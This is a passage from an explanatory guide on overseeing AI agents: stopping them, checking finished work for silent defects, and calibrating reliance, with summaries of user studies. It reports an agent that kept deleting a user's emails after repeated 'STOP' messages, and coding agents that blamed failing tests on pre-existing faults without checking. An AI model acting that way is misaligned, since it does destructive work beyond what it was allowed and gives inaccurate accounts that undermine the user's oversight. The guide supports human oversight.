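At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one with a note to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except messages on a keep list. Yue ran to the Mac mini and shut down all the processes. Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, and Windows Central reports that it deleted hundreds of emails, while the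 AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete.

Her messages probably failed because the software did not recognise them as stop commands. OpenClaw stops a run when a user sends certain phrases as separate messages. Release notes published within days of the incident list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as new stop phrases (OpenClaw, 2026). The version Yue was running is unknown, but if it lacked these phrases, it would have passed her messages to the agent as ordinary conversation. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, which describes a later version, such messages reach the agent only between steps and do not interrupt a command in progress. In some modes, they wait until the run ends.

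Yue had tested the agent, given it a clear rule and noticed the problem while it was happening. She still called the incident a "rookie mistake" and said the test inbox had made her overconfident. That inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of success there were no evidence that the rule would survive in a large one.

Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, argued that if Meta's head of AI safety has such problems, everyone should be asking how to make sure these systems are rigorously tested (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). The case shows that a competent user with a clear rule can still fail when the rule depends on what the agent retains and the stop command depends on how the software interprets a message. Since Yue wanted only suggestions, an email credential that allowed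 reading but not deleting would have protected the inbox even after the agent lost the rule. One case can't show how often experts fail, though, and alignment research is a different skill from operating an agent.

### Stopping and correcting the agent

A user who sees a dangerous action should stop the agent before asking for an explanation. The following order is sensible, although nobody has tested it as a procedure.

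1. **Use the real stop control.** This may be a button or an exact command. OpenClaw now lists 20 English phrases that work, including the three Yue tried, but only if the message contains nothing else. Adding a reason can turn a command into conversation.
2. **Look at the system the agent was changing.** The inbox or database will show whether the changes have ended. A reply of "I've stopped" is weaker evidence.
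3. **If the agent continues, cut it off from outside.** The user can shut down its processes or revoke its credential with the email provider or other service.
4. **Before restarting, find out what is half done.** An agent that stops between cancelling one flight and booking another leaves the traveller without a seat.

For smaller faults, the user can send a correction while the agent keeps working. Many products call this steering, though Passi and Singh use that word for preparation before the run. The user needs to know when the correction will reach the agent. In Docker's simplified terminal interface for its agents, pressing Enter sends a message into the current turn, while Alt+Enter holds it until the turn has finished. Replit has a queue for later messages, a "Steer now" option that moves a queued message into the current turn, and a separate stop button. A message that OpenClaw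 reports as "queued" has not yet changed what the agent is doing.

Several short corrections sent in a hurry may reach the agent at different steps and contradict each other. It is safer to send one message that covers what should change, what still applies and what to do about finished work. The furniture retailer's manager might write, "Leave out trade customers from now on. Everything else in the brief still applies. List any trade customers you have already archived, but don't change them back yet." If the agent has misunderstood the goal, it is probably better to stop and start a new run with a complete brief, because the misunderstanding remains in the old conversation. A correction that must last through a long run belongs in a file that the harness reloads, or in the permission settings if software can enforce it.

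### Testing the stop control

The safest time to test a stop control is before the agent has access to anything valuable. The user can ask the agent to add a numbered line every few seconds to a text file in an otherwise empty folder. They can then stop it from the device they expect to use in practice, such as a phone, and count the lines that appear afterwards.

A stop that works once may fail under other conditions. The user can repeat the test while a long command is running, and again after the agent has started other agents to help it. To test for Yue's problem, they can tell the agent not to go past line 100 without permission, then give it enough harmless reading to trigger compaction and see whether it still stops at line 100. They should also try revoking the credential, and check that the agent doesn't resume when the computer restarts.

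The results help to estimate how much damage a failure could do:

actions completed before the stop = actions per second × (seconds to notice + seconds to stop)

Suppose an agent deletes two emails a second, and the user takes one minute to notice and another three minutes to stop it. The agent deletes 480 emails. A stop control that works within five seconds would reduce the loss to 130, including the 120 deleted before the user noticed. Limiting the agent to one deletion every ten seconds would reduce the loss to 24, even if the user still took three minutes to stop it.

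A stop control is little help when a single action does all the damage, as in the PocketOS deletion. Actions like that need a block, a delay or an approval request beforehand.

When nobody is watching an agent, a mistake may go unnoticed all night. Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer at the consulting firm West Monroe, told Goldman that scanning LinkedIn messages or tracking the news were reasonable jobs for an agent while its user sleeps, but he was not sure about letting one answer customer feedback. An agent can send customers hundreds of wrong replies before anyone wakes up, which is worse than wasting a night reading the news.

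## Checking finished work

When a run ends, the user has to decide whether to accept the result. Some faults are obvious, such as a program that crashes or an empty spreadsheet. A silent defect is an error in finished work that produces no warning and passes the checks supplied. A user can spend a long time reviewing the work without finding one, because many checks give the same result whether or not the defect is there.

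### Generic and diagnostic checks

A generic check shows that the work looks finished, for example that the file opens, the program runs, or the columns add up. The result of a diagnostic check depends on whether the agent made a particular mistake. A check that is diagnostic for one mistake can be useless for another. After an agent has removed duplicates from a charity's member list, a search for remaining duplicates will show whether it missed any. The search won't show whether the agent also deleted one member of every married couple, so the membership secretary has to look up a couple to find that mistake.

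Probability theory gives an exact version of this idea:

odds that the work is right after a pass = odds before × P(pass if right) ÷ P(pass if wrong)

If wrong work would pass as often as right work, the two probabilities cancel and the user has learned nothing from the pass.

Coding agents usually report that their own tests passed. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such a report predicts working software. Ten agents, running on models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, built software features in stages, and hidden tests determined whether each stage worked. Overall, 50.4% of stages worked, compared with 52.7% of those where the agent's last test had passed. These figures imply that the agents' tests passed for about 77% of the stages that worked and 70% of those that didn't, so a pass was only weak evidence that a stage worked. Nobody corrected the agents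 between stages, and many failures came from earlier errors that the agents never revisited. A passing test is probably better evidence on a short, self-contained job.

In 321 of the 367 stages where the last test failed, the agent said that the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. It had run the same test on the starting code to check this in only 23 of those 321 stages. A user who gets this explanation can ask the agent to run that check.

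Breaking the work on purpose is one way to find out whether a check can detect errors. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) ran agents' tests once on working code and again after replacing the relevant code with a version that did nothing. A useful test passes the first time and fails the second. In one task, the code processed incoming email, and the broken version always returned zero. GPT-5.4 had written a test using messages that the program had already received, for which the right answer was also zero, so the test passed both times. The reference solution used cases with visible effects, such as a mailbox that should shrink from three messages to one.

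Raghavendra and colleagues found that agents tend to test what a program should do and rarely test what it should not do or what should stay the same. Users can do the missing tests without knowing how to program, as these examples based on earlier cases show.

| Finished work | Generic check | Diagnostic check | Mistake it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expense claims | The total equals the sum of the rows. | Compare a foreign receipt with its claim. | The agent entered the foreign amount without converting it. |
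| Member list without duplicates | No duplicates remain. | Look up a married couple. | The agent deleted one of them. |
| Archived customer records | The number of archived records looks right. | Look up a customer with an open complaint. | The agent ignored the exception. |
| Research report | The links work. | Compare the patients, place and period in the report with those in the question. | The agent answered a different question. |

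### How often people find silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether people make diagnostic checks when nothing prompts them to. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Several described staying busy with an agent without thinking about its work. One said that even a long exchange could be mindless if it consisted of replies such as "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this."

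The main experiment had 36 participants aged 19 to 35, who all knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct function, one with a silent defect and one with a visible failure. The first two passed the supplied checks, and the third failed with a comment that explained the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to pass the supplied checks before moving on, but were warned in the instructions that these covered only basic functionality.

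Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. This directly measures u in the first section's formula, the share of errors the user catches, for one kind of error and one group of people. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), the participant rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly the same whether they had resolved the defect (4.30 in the first round) or not (4.12).

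The rate depended heavily on the defect.

| Task | Silent defect | Case that exposes it | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Merges classes that are back to back | One class ends exactly when the next begins | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops a member from their second class | One member attends two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading listed, not the latest | Two readings appear out of order | 4 of 12 |
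| Order a waiting list | Keeps a member's first request listed, not the earliest | The earlier request appears second | 5 of 11 |
| Merge tags regardless of capitals | Separates "HIIT" and "hiit" again while sorting | The same tag appears in both forms | 6 of 12 |
| Total each member's bill | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

The overall figure of 39% would therefore have been quite different with another set of defects. People's confidence did not indicate which defects were difficult. It averaged 4.08 on the overlapping classes, where only one person in 12 succeeded.

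Self-rated programming skill predicted success. The six beginners resolved 16.7% of their silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1% and the seven advanced programmers 57.1%. The beginner and advanced groups were so small that one more success would have raised the beginners' rate by about eight percentage points. Experience delegating work to AI agents was not associated with success.

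Activity was a poor sign of careful checking. Typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish participants who resolved a defect from those who missed it, and eye movements and heart rate did not do so reliably. Participants who succeeded took longer (10.8 minutes on average, against 5.8) and spent more of that time not typing (62%, against 43%). They may have been reading and thinking, although some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect.

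Participants' sense of how thoroughly they had checked was more useful than their confidence in the result. The sixteen who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. Comparing ratings between people was much less informative. A user might therefore do better to ask "Did I check this more carefully than usual?" than "Am I sure it's right?"

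### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues traced each of the 71 cases to the point where the checking succeeded or stopped. In 65 of them, the participant did more than run the supplied checks, so at most six of the 43 failures came from running only those checks. The failures ended as follows.

| What the participant did | Failures |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
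| Added only generic checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't manage to repair it | 4 |

In 35 cases the participant produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and 26 of those ended in a repair. Only two of the other 36 cases ended in a repair, both after the participant inspected and edited the code directly. The main difficulty was therefore thinking of a check that the faulty code could fail. One participant noticed that the supplied example for the tags contained no mixed-case text, tried some and saw the code fail. Another said they "assumed the solution was correct" when the tests and the supplied checks passed.

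The billing task shows what such a check looks like. The agent had to calculate each member's total from approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges. Its code correctly ignored cancelled charges, but it also ignored refunds, which it should have subtracted. The amounts below are invented.

| Test | Right total | Total from the defective code | Exposes the defect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges of $40 and $25 | $65 | $65 | No |
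| A charge of $40 and a cancelled charge of $25 | $40 | $40 | No |
| A charge of $40 and a refund of $40 | $0 | $40 | Yes |
| A charge of $40 and a refund of $15 | $25 | $40 | Yes |

The first two tests don't check how the program handles refunds, however many times the user repeats them with different amounts. The second is tempting because it does test one of the requirements. The equal refund works well because anyone can see that the member should owe nothing. But a program that returned zero for every refund would also pass, much as the broken email program passed GPT-5.4's test. The partial refund would catch that error.

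Writing down the expected total before running the test also helps, although the experiment didn't test this advice. Five participants saw the revealing result without recognizing what it meant, and someone who has written "$0" will find it harder to accept $40 as plausible.

The tasks were short, with planted defects and nothing at stake. One participant said they would have checked more on a serious job. Real projects contain far more code, which makes every step harder, but they also involve people who know the business and might think of refunds sooner.

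### After feedback and after a visible failure

Participants saw the results for their first three functions before they began the second round. The share of silent defects they resolved rose from 27.8% (10 of 36) to 51.4% (18 of 35). They made extra checks no more often, in about 92% of cases in the first round and 91% in the second, but they recognised the defect in 54.3% of cases, up from 30.6%.

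Feedback of this kind is a form of training, and the improvement is large for such a brief intervention. The experiment can't show that feedback caused it, because every participant received the feedback and had also practiced on three tasks by then. Some of the gain may also be specific to the experiment. One participant concluded from the results that there might be "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly afterward. Confidence hardly changed, averaging 4.17 on silent-defect tasks in the first round and 4.09 in the second.

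A visible failure seemed to have a much shorter effect. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the defect came in the very next task, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came between. This fits the idea that a visible failure makes people careful and a single success makes them relax again. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but the 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Participants who had not yet met a visible failure in the round resolved about 39%, so the 50% is a modest improvement, and most of the contrast depends on the very low figure from those six people.

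If the effect is real, a user should be most wary of the agent's work just after the agent has done something well. A fixed routine, such as running one diagnostic check on every finished job, doesn't depend on how alert the user is after the last result.

### Tests and reviews by an AI

Many users ask the agent to write tests and then read through them. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, studied whether such reading works. An assertion is a line of code that states something that must be true of a program's result. Eighty-six Python programmers each judged ten AI-written assertions, half of them wrong. They recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the wrong ones as wrong, no better than guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

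One program listed the items that two lists had in common, without repeats. An incorrect assertion about the program's output looked sensible but required an item to be repeated whenever the first list contained it twice. A reader needs a concrete example, such as a list with two 1s, to see the error.

Plain-language explanations gave no overall benefit. Poor explanations led to lower accuracy than good ones, and to higher confidence than no explanation. The assertions came from older models, but the experiment tested how people judged them, and there is no obvious reason people would read a newer model's mistakes more critically.

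An agent's tests can share its misreading of the task. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), a study of agents that write tests along with their code, most of the programs that failed the project's own tests had passed the agent's. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes agents that wrote a version of make, a program that programmers use to build software. Their version passed every test the agents wrote, but at first it could build little more than a simple program. Trying it on real software exposed missing features, which took about another week to add.

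*Beyond Test Presence* (2026), which compared tests in open-source projects, found that agents' assertions were not dramatically weaker than people's. The problem is that an agent's tests are not independent of its own interpretation of the task. Real software was a good test of make because the people who wrote that software had never read the agent's interpretation.

A second AI that reads the work gives some independence, but redoing part of the work gives more. *VADE* (2026) examined 133 defects in finance and law analyses, all found by reproducing an analysis independently and comparing the results. An AI inspector given the uncorrected analyses and the evidence found 57% of the defects and missed 32% entirely. Of the 42 it missed, 29 had required a change to the main conclusion. Because the study included only defects that reproduction had caught, it doesn't show what the inspector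 would have found that reproduction missed.

AI reviewers may be especially bad at noticing omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports this for clinical notes, and none of the five kinds of remedy it tried helped the AI judges detect omissions well enough to be useful. So users who ask a second AI for a review should also check for omissions themselves, starting from the original instruction rather than the finished work. If a report has many figures, they can also pick an important one and calculate it from the source before looking at the agent's version.

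### Reading the agent's record of its work

Many agents provide a trace, a record of their steps with explanations and often screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people use traces to find errors. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

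In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and could intervene as they liked. Among the attempts that finished, the result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten searches for tuna recipes and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. In the one failed pizza order, the participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart held only two.

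Participants found the traces long and repetitive, so the second study tried three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a "specification" that listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
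| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Each kind of summary came with different questions, which may explain some of the differences in results. The participants' reasons are more informative, and those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process was reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process. A sensible plan is only a generic sign of quality, because an agent can visit the right websites in the right order and still copy the wrong number. Participants did worst on wrong answers when they saw the flowchart, which drew attention to the plan.

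For the third study, the researchers added a specification to the ordinary trace and linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Average time when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s |
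| Confidence when they found an error (1–7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that people found 13 of the 24 errors with either display. They made two more correct judgements with the new display because they rejected fewer correct answers. They also found errors about 40 seconds faster, but they became more confident whether they were right or wrong, and their confidence rose most when they had missed an error.

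With 12 participants, these estimates are rough. The plausible range for the time saving includes no saving, and the range for the rise in confidence after a missed error only just excludes zero. Participants could also redo the task in the browser, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays.

Part of the false confidence may have come from green ticks beside the requirements. The researchers prepared the display by hand from the agent's trace, so it showed a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. An automatic version could have the same flaw. Participants also tended to check what was easy to confirm, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. The list of assumptions is probably the most useful part of the display, because it shows choices that the user may want to reverse. For everything else, the trace is best used to decide what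 to check in the cart itself.

### How many items to check

Some agents produce hundreds of similar items, such as customer records or product descriptions, and nobody will inspect them all. The usual solution is what auditors call discovery sampling. *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling*, a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, explains that auditors inspect a sample they expect to be clean and treat any defect as a reason to act.

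If a share d of the items is defective, the chance that n random checks include at least one defective item is

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

To make this chance at least C, the user needs

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − d), rounded up

If 5% of items are defective, a reviewer needs to check 59 randomly chosen items to have a 95% chance of finding at least one defect, as Durivage (2014) calculates for factory inspections in *Sample Sizes*. If 1% are defective, the reviewer needs to check 299.

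The formula assumes that the checker recognises every defect they meet. If they recognise only a share r, then d becomes r × d. If 5% of items are defective and a checker recognises 40% of defects, they will notice something wrong in 2% of the items they examine. They need 149 checks for a 95% chance of noticing at least one defect, and after 59 checks the chance is only 70%.

| Share of items defective | Checks needed if the checker recognises every defect | If they recognise 80% | If they recognise 40% |
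|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 | 74 |
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 149 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 748 |

A recognition rate of 40% is realistic for some work. Programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* resolved 39% of silent defects, and experts in *EduPanel* (2026) who reviewed an AI's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors. The rate may fall as agents improve. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so very accurate output can take more effort to verify.

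Many records can be defective even when a checker finds no errors in a sample. If a perfect checker finds nothing wrong in a sample of 59 of the furniture retailer's 1,500 archived records, the manager can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the records, or about 75, are defective. If the checker recognises only 40% of defects, the same result allows the manager to be 95% confident only that the defect rate is below about 12%, or 186 records.

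GAO's *Statistical Sampling*, a guide from the US Congress's audit agency, says a sample does not have to be a fixed percentage of the whole. Batch size makes a noticeable difference only when the sample is more than about 5% of the batch. In a batch of 100 with five defective items, for example, 45 checks by a perfect checker are enough. The sample has to be random, because the first 59 rows may all be old customers with simple records. If the agent chooses the rows, the check is no longer independent of the agent.

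The arithmetic also assumes that the checker has an independent 40% chance of recognising each defective item. This may be badly wrong for an agent's work, because an agent that misunderstands a rule tends to break it in the same way every time. Suppose a checker always recognises 40% of the kinds of mistake an agent might make and never recognises the other 60%. If every defect in the batch is of one kind, the checker has about a 40% chance of noticing it, whether they examine 149 items or all 1,500. For example, someone who checks bills without comparing them with the refunds will approve every wrong one.

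Improving the checks therefore helps more than adding checks. Doubling the recognition rate from 40% to 80% halves the number of checks needed, from 149 to 74, even when the manager has a new chance to spot the mistake in each defective item. The manager can also examine a few items outside the random sample where a mistake is most likely, such as customers with unpaid invoices or no order date. This can reveal a mistake sooner, but these items don't count towards the 59 because the manager didn't choose them at random.

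Software can check some properties across the whole batch, as in the retailer's comparison with last night's backup. The manager can then use the sample for questions of judgement, such as whether a customer's email amounts to an open complaint. Where a single error would be serious, as in a batch of payments, a clean sample is not enough, and a person or a program has to check every item before the money is sent.

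## Deciding how far to rely on the agent

No user has time to check everything an agent does, so users also have to decide how much to accept on trust. Most experiments on this decision concern AI advice. A person answers a question, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer. This task is simpler than supervising an agent, but it shows whether people change their answers when they should.

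### Two rates of reliance

Suppose the furniture retailer's manager reads emails from 20 customers and decides whether each customer has an open complaint. The manager then sees the agent's answers and makes a final decision.

| Manager's first answer | Agent's answer | Customers | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 9 | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | 5 | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | 1 |
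| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0 |

The adoption rate is how often a person who was wrong accepts correct advice. Here the manager did so for four out of five customers, or 80%. The resistance rate is how often a person who was right rejects incorrect advice. The manager did so for one out of four customers, or 25%. Researchers call these rates relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, and both would ideally be 100%.

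The manager's accuracy rose from 13 customers out of 20 to 14, but the agent was also right about 14, so the manager would have done just as well by copying its answers. A manager with perfect rates would have been right about 18.

The resistance rate resembles u, the share of an agent's errors that the user catches, but it covers only cases where the person already had the right answer. Users often have no answer of their own before seeing an agent's result, which probably makes errors harder to catch.

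### The effect of a supporting citation

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both rates among 46 physicians who treat skin conditions. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions with help from CORA, a system that answers medical questions and cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and kept or changed their own answer. Nobody told them which answers were right.

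Across the 736 case-responses, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Their adoption rate was 64.3% and their resistance rate was 64.6%, so they neither copied CORA nor ignored it. Both rates depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported CORA's answer.

| | No citation judged supportive | At least one citation judged supportive |
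|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Resisted incorrect advice | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Physicians had good reason to trust CORA more when a citation supported its answer. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support and on 65.8% of the others. But the physician is needed as a safeguard only when CORA is wrong, and one who checks less carefully after seeing a convincing citation will miss many of the errors that come with one. When CORA was wrong, the physicians gave up 17 correct answers, and in 15 of those cases they had judged a citation supportive.

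A passage can be about the right disease and drug without containing any evidence for the answer. Passing tests, working links and green ticks can likewise mislead a user, because they can accompany an agent's work without showing that it is correct.

The study does not prove that citations caused the difference. The physicians judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have been more likely to think the passages supported it. The resistance rates also come from very few cases, and the 35% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%.

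Showing people evidence without the AI's conclusion may be safer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of help for people checking facts in cases where the AI was fairly unsure. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people who saw only the search results and the evidence were 79.3% accurate, compared with 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, the evidence did not measurably lower accuracy. A user can do something similar by asking an agent for the relevant passages before its conclusion.

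### Why knowledgeable people accept wrong output

Expertise only partly protects against over-reliance. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists were shown suggested ratings, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

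| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group was right less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But these figures don't predict performance in a clinic. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the AI was simulated, its 30% error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and no patient was at risk. The radiologists also never rated the images without suggestions, so nobody can calculate how many correct judgements they gave up.

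In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% when the AI gave false findings. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable in both cases.

The type of advice may help explain why experts resisted it better in the second study. There, the AI marked a place on the scan that an expert could inspect, while a BI-RADS suggestion assesses the whole image. Sánchez suggests that advice is hard to use well when checking it takes much the same reasoning as solving the problem alone. This suggestion remains untested, but many agent tasks are hard to check in this way. To check a summary of 40 contracts for omissions, for example, a lawyer has to read the contracts.

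People can also rely too much on an AI when it flags nothing. Sánchez describes a study of ten breast-screening readers who examined the same images with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71% without prompts and 39% with them. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. Still, an agent that reports no problems could have the same effect.

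Some people have the necessary knowledge but stop using it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice gave up answers they knew or could have worked out, yet became more confident. Paying them for accuracy partly corrected this, which suggests the advice had reduced their willingness to think for themselves more than their ability to do so. Their confidence was no better a guide to accuracy than that of the programmers who accepted code with hidden defects.

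People defer to human experts as well as to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. In another trial, wrong AI advice misled physicians who had all completed AI training, so knowing about AI errors may not be enough to prevent deference.

### The cost of too little trust

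Some people make the opposite mistake more often. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced trivia players competed in teams over 24 matches. On one type of question, a team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, compared with 59.4% for an AI teammate picked at random.

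Under-reliance meant keeping a wrong answer when an AI had offered the right one, and it happened in 3.9% of such cases. Over-reliance meant giving up a right answer when at least one AI was wrong, and it happened in 1.7%. These teams relied on AI far more successfully than the physicians did. The comparison slightly overstates their success, because a team counted as resisting bad advice even when its other AI teammate agreed with the team's right answer.

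Agreement from an AI could also entrench a team's mistake. Under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one. Teams also abandoned a correct answer more than 10% of the time when both AIs gave the same wrong one.

Another part of the game was closer to using an agent. The AIs could answer without the team seeing the answer first, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. A team could mute an AI it no longer trusted. In hindsight, 73% of the decisions to mute came too late and 18% came too early. The early ones missed the best moment by more, an average of 9.8 questions in a game of 20. So when teams delegated, overtrust was more common but undertrust was more extreme. Muting still helped eight of the nine teams.

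Undertrust causes many avoidable errors when the AI is usually better than the person. The counts published by Chanda and colleagues imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of cases, about five percentage points more often than the physicians who used it. The physicians failed to adopt 61 of CORA's correct answers and gave up 17 correct answers of their own when CORA was wrong. A misdiagnosis is equally bad for the patient whether the physician trusted the AI too little or too much.

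Other studies have also found that people helped by a model do worse than the model alone. In a trial described by Sánchez, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on difficult medical cases. Physicians who could consult it scored 76%, hardly better than the 74% of those who could not. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) tested people's ability to detect lies with help from an accurate model. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, people with the model's help scored 0.76, and the model alone scored 0.90.

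Overconfidence may explain part of the gap. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people gave too little weight to confident AI predictions, mostly because they overestimated their own judgement. Their estimates of the AI's reliability were about right. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave the uncertain ones to people. The experiment used GPT-4o, but in the paper's August 2026 version, the researchers estimate that with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, adding people would improve accuracy only negligibly.

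These studies count every error equally, and most involve questions with one right answer. An agent that is right more often than its user can still delete the one folder that the user knows is irreplaceable. A user who doubts a result can check it or overrule it. Checking a correct result takes some time, but overruling it creates an error, so it makes sense to check readily and to overrule the agent only when the check turns up a reason.

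### What changes when errors become rare

If an agent's error rate falls from one job in ten to one in 1,000, each check takes as long as before but prevents a hundredth as many errors on average. Checkers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, as the previous section mentioned. According to *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), this tendency, called the prevalence effect, can lead reviewers to make the same mistakes when they all see the same low rate of problems.

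The pay needed to keep people attentive when overseeing AI also rises sharply as the AI improves, according to research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI's errors disappear.

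A simplified version shows why. Suppose an employer pays a bonus for each correct job. A check improves the worker's chance of the bonus only if the agent has made an error and the check finds it, so the worker has a financial reason to check only if

bonus > cost of the check ÷ (p × u)

Here p is the agent's error rate and u is the share of errors that the check finds. If a check costs the worker $5 worth of effort and finds 80% of errors, the bonus has to exceed $62.50 when 10% of jobs contain an error and $6,250 when 0.1% do. An employer could avoid such large bonuses by rewarding workers for finding errors that it plants as often as it likes.

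Skill may decline as well. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models people who learn from diagnosing an AI's failures and lose skill on the cases they leave to it. To keep their skill constant, they have to work on this share of cases themselves:

share = f ÷ (g × p + f)

The less often the AI fails, the larger the share of cases people have to work on to maintain their skill, because each case is less likely to give them a failure to diagnose. If diagnosing a failure restores skill at ten times the rate at which skill fades, people have to work on half of the cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, and on 91% when it fails 1% of the time. This pattern holds as long as people learn less from checking correct output than from diagnosing a failure.

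Some early evidence points to such a decline. Sánchez cites a study of 19 doctors in Poland who used AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, they found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients during the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4% during the three months after. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a different mix of patients.

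Meanwhile, each missed error may do more damage. A deployer that sees an agent succeed for months may give it wider permissions and remove other safeguards, and colleagues may stop looking at its output. If errors become ten times rarer but each one does ten times as much damage, the expected damage is the same as before.

### When a check is worth its cost

Relying on an agent without checking is reasonable when the expected saving from a check is less than the cost of making it:

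p × u × (C − R) < k

The symbols p and u mean the same as before. C is the cost of an error that nobody catches in time, R is the cost of repairing one that the check finds, and k is the cost of the check.

For example, the furniture retailer's agent writes orders to suppliers. Checking an order costs $5 of the manager's time and finds 80% of wrong orders. A wrong order for ordinary stock costs $20 to correct before it goes out and $500 after delivery. Each error found saves $480, so checking breaks even when 1.3% of orders are wrong (5 ÷ (0.8 × 480)). A wrong custom-made order that the supplier won't take back costs $20,000.

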